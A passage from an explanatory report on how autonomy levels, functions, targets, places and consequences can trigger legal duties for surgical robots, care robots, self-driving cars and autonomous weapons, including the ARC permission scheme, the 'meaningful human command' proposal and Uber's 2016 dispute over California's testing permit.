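This law works well with something close to a level because the boundary between the levels is whether someone has a duty to watch the road. It would be unfair to prosecute a person for failing to watch when the law didn't require it.

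### Approving a surgical robot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies medical devices by risk and doesn't use the surgical levels to decide how to approve a robot. A simple machine can therefore face a strict examination if its failure could kill. Most surgical robots reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA looks at what the device is for, how it works, and whether any differences raise new questions about safety.

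All the robots that Lee and colleagues graded had FDA clearance, and no rule required the few at level 3 to take a stricter regulatory route because of their grade. Autonomy can still matter indirectly if letting a robot make the cuts raises a safety question that the older device did not.

If each new robot is compared with an older device and does only slightly more by itself, every comparison may look reasonable, although the latest robot has little in common with the first. The FDA could treat a rise in grade as a warning and ask for clinical tests whenever one occurs.

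### Permission for one task in one place

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a more detailed system for robots in places such as hospitals, care homes and warehouses. Eide and Holt argue that showing a robot can do something should not count as permission for it to do so. ARC, short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, would require three approvals. Testers would check that the AI model respects physical safety limits, an independent body would certify the whole robot, and the place using it would authorise one robot for one kind of task at one site.

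The autonomy levels run from A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, to A5, which Eide and Holt provide no way to reach. The closest contact that a task involves limits the level:

- A robot that physically helps someone, for example to change position in bed, can go no higher than A2 and needs live supervision.
- A robot that takes part in clinical treatment can go no higher than A1, and medical staff remain responsible for the action.

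Other limits depend on the place and the software. Good results in a care home don't count towards permission to work in a private house. A robot that learns on site can't be graded above A3, because after a month it may no longer behave like the machine the assessors tested.

Permission is provisional at first. In one example, a robot working among care-home residents at A3 would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It would also need to follow the prescribed fallback steps in at least 98 percent of cases and have no unresolved incident involving a minor injury or near miss. Such an incident would automatically suspend the permission, and any harm to a vulnerable person would revoke it.

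The limit of one intervention in 400 hours is a weak test. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs help twice as often as the limit permits would still have about a 41 percent chance of passing. Eide and Holt say they haven't validated the thresholds and expect to revise them.

The cap on contact is easy to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a robot touches people. But a robot can do serious harm without touching anyone, for instance by delivering the wrong pills. The cap may also be too strict for surgery. TSolution One has FDA clearance, but it mills bone by itself once a surgeon has approved the plan, which seems to go beyond the assisted work that A1 allows. Eide and Holt's company, Wybe Labs, wrote the standards for two of the three approvals, so it has an interest in their adoption, although it proposes that independent bodies do the certifying.

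### Command instead of control

Some military researchers want to replace meaningful human control with a looser idea. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages its every move. They think that as machines do more, the person should become a commander.

Hepworth and colleagues use mission command as their model, the approach that most Western armies officially follow. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the limits and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. The Australian doctrine they use treats control as narrower than command, limited to authority over how others carry out orders. The commander remains responsible and accountable.

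Meaningful human control needn't mean approving every attack, though their criticism applies to that demand. Many supporters of such control would accept limits on area, time and target type, much like a commander's limits.

Mission command also depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant told to stop supplies crossing a bridge will probably hold fire if the next lorry is full of refugees, but a drone with a target profile for lorries won't unless someone anticipated the case. Hepworth and colleagues concede part of this, since they answer "Yes and No" to whether a machine can meet the principle for several principles of mission command.

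The proposal could still impose real duties. It cites monitoring the situation and assessing progress as one of the functions of command. The unit that reportedly sent ten drones to Bakhmut without any link or video could not have monitored the attack or assessed its progress while it was happening. If a law allowed command to replace control, it would have to specify whether launching a weapon and inspecting the results later was enough.

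### Describing a machine as one level lower

When duties begin at a certain grade of autonomy, makers benefit from keeping their systems just below it. An American developer whose weapon counts as semi-autonomous avoids two senior reviews, and a carmaker whose system stays at level 2 leaves the driver responsible for crashes.

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, which cost $150 and which about 20 companies already had. Permit holders had to report crashes and how often the person in the car took over. Uber refused to apply, arguing that the law covered only cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them, and that its own cars needed someone to monitor them.

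The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and, a week after the launch, revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. The company obtained the California permit the following year.

Uber was right that its operators had the same duty to watch the road as a driver at level 2. But it was developing cars that would eventually drive without them, and California had created the permit to keep track of such tests. Uber used the operator's presence as a reason to avoid the state's oversight. Fifteen months later, an Uber operator in Arizona was watching a television show when her car killed a pedestrian. A permit might not have prevented the death, but the crash shows that having an operator in the seat doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching the road.

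A state can use a nominal approver in the same way. If the law requires a person to approve each attack, an army can comply by sending one officer hundreds of targets an hour to approve with a button. Inspectors would find that the weapon never attacked without approval. They would learn more from how long each approval took and how often the officer refused.

Companies sometimes have the opposite incentive. A maker may tell regulators that its car only assists the driver and tell customers that it drives itself. The British Act makes this riskier by restricting certain marketing terms for cars without authorisation. Lawmakers can also have the government, rather than the maker, decide which cars count as self-driving, as Britain did.

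### What should trigger a duty

| The duty depends on | Example | What an inspector can check | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Senior review of autonomous weapons | Whether the weapon can attack without an operator's choice | A semi-autonomous weapon with a careless operator |
| Function | A person must approve every attack | Whether the weapon waits | Approvals given too quickly |
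| Target | No attacks on people | The sensors and the target profile | People in or near a permitted target |
| Place | Permission for one site or area | Location records and map limits | People who enter the area later |
| Consequence | Suspension after an injury | Injury and accident reports | Harm that hasn't happened yet |

Levels of autonomy are most useful for deciding who has a duty. A driver needs to know whether to watch the road, and a court needs to know whether the driver had to. Levels are much less useful for deciding what a machine may do. A ban on every weapon above level 5, for example, would cover both a gun that protects a ship from missiles and a drone that hunts people through a town.

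Rules about targets distinguish between those two weapons. Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, as the Red Cross proposes, would allow attacks on air-defence radars but not on lorries or propane tanks, however good the software was. An army could attack some lawful targets, such as a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, only if a person selected them. That restriction seems acceptable where civilians use the same roads, though less so for the soldiers the ammunition would be used against.

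Enforcing even this rule would require showing that a weapon was autonomous, because the rule wouldn't restrict attacks on targets that people had chosen. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information doesn't always reveal how far a person was involved in an attack. Rules about place and consequence are easier for outsiders to apply, because investigators can usually establish where a drone exploded and whom it killed, even when its computer has been destroyed. But such rules can only be applied after an attack, so they work mainly by deterring the next one.

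The Pentagon's exemptions already combine several of these tests. A weapon that an operator can stop still needs the review unless it is defending something and fires only at objects. A law could likewise limit a loitering munition to attacking radars, over a stated area of sea, for two hours, on the orders of a named officer who would answer for the result. The weapon's level of autonomy would then determine only whether that officer had to approve the final dive.
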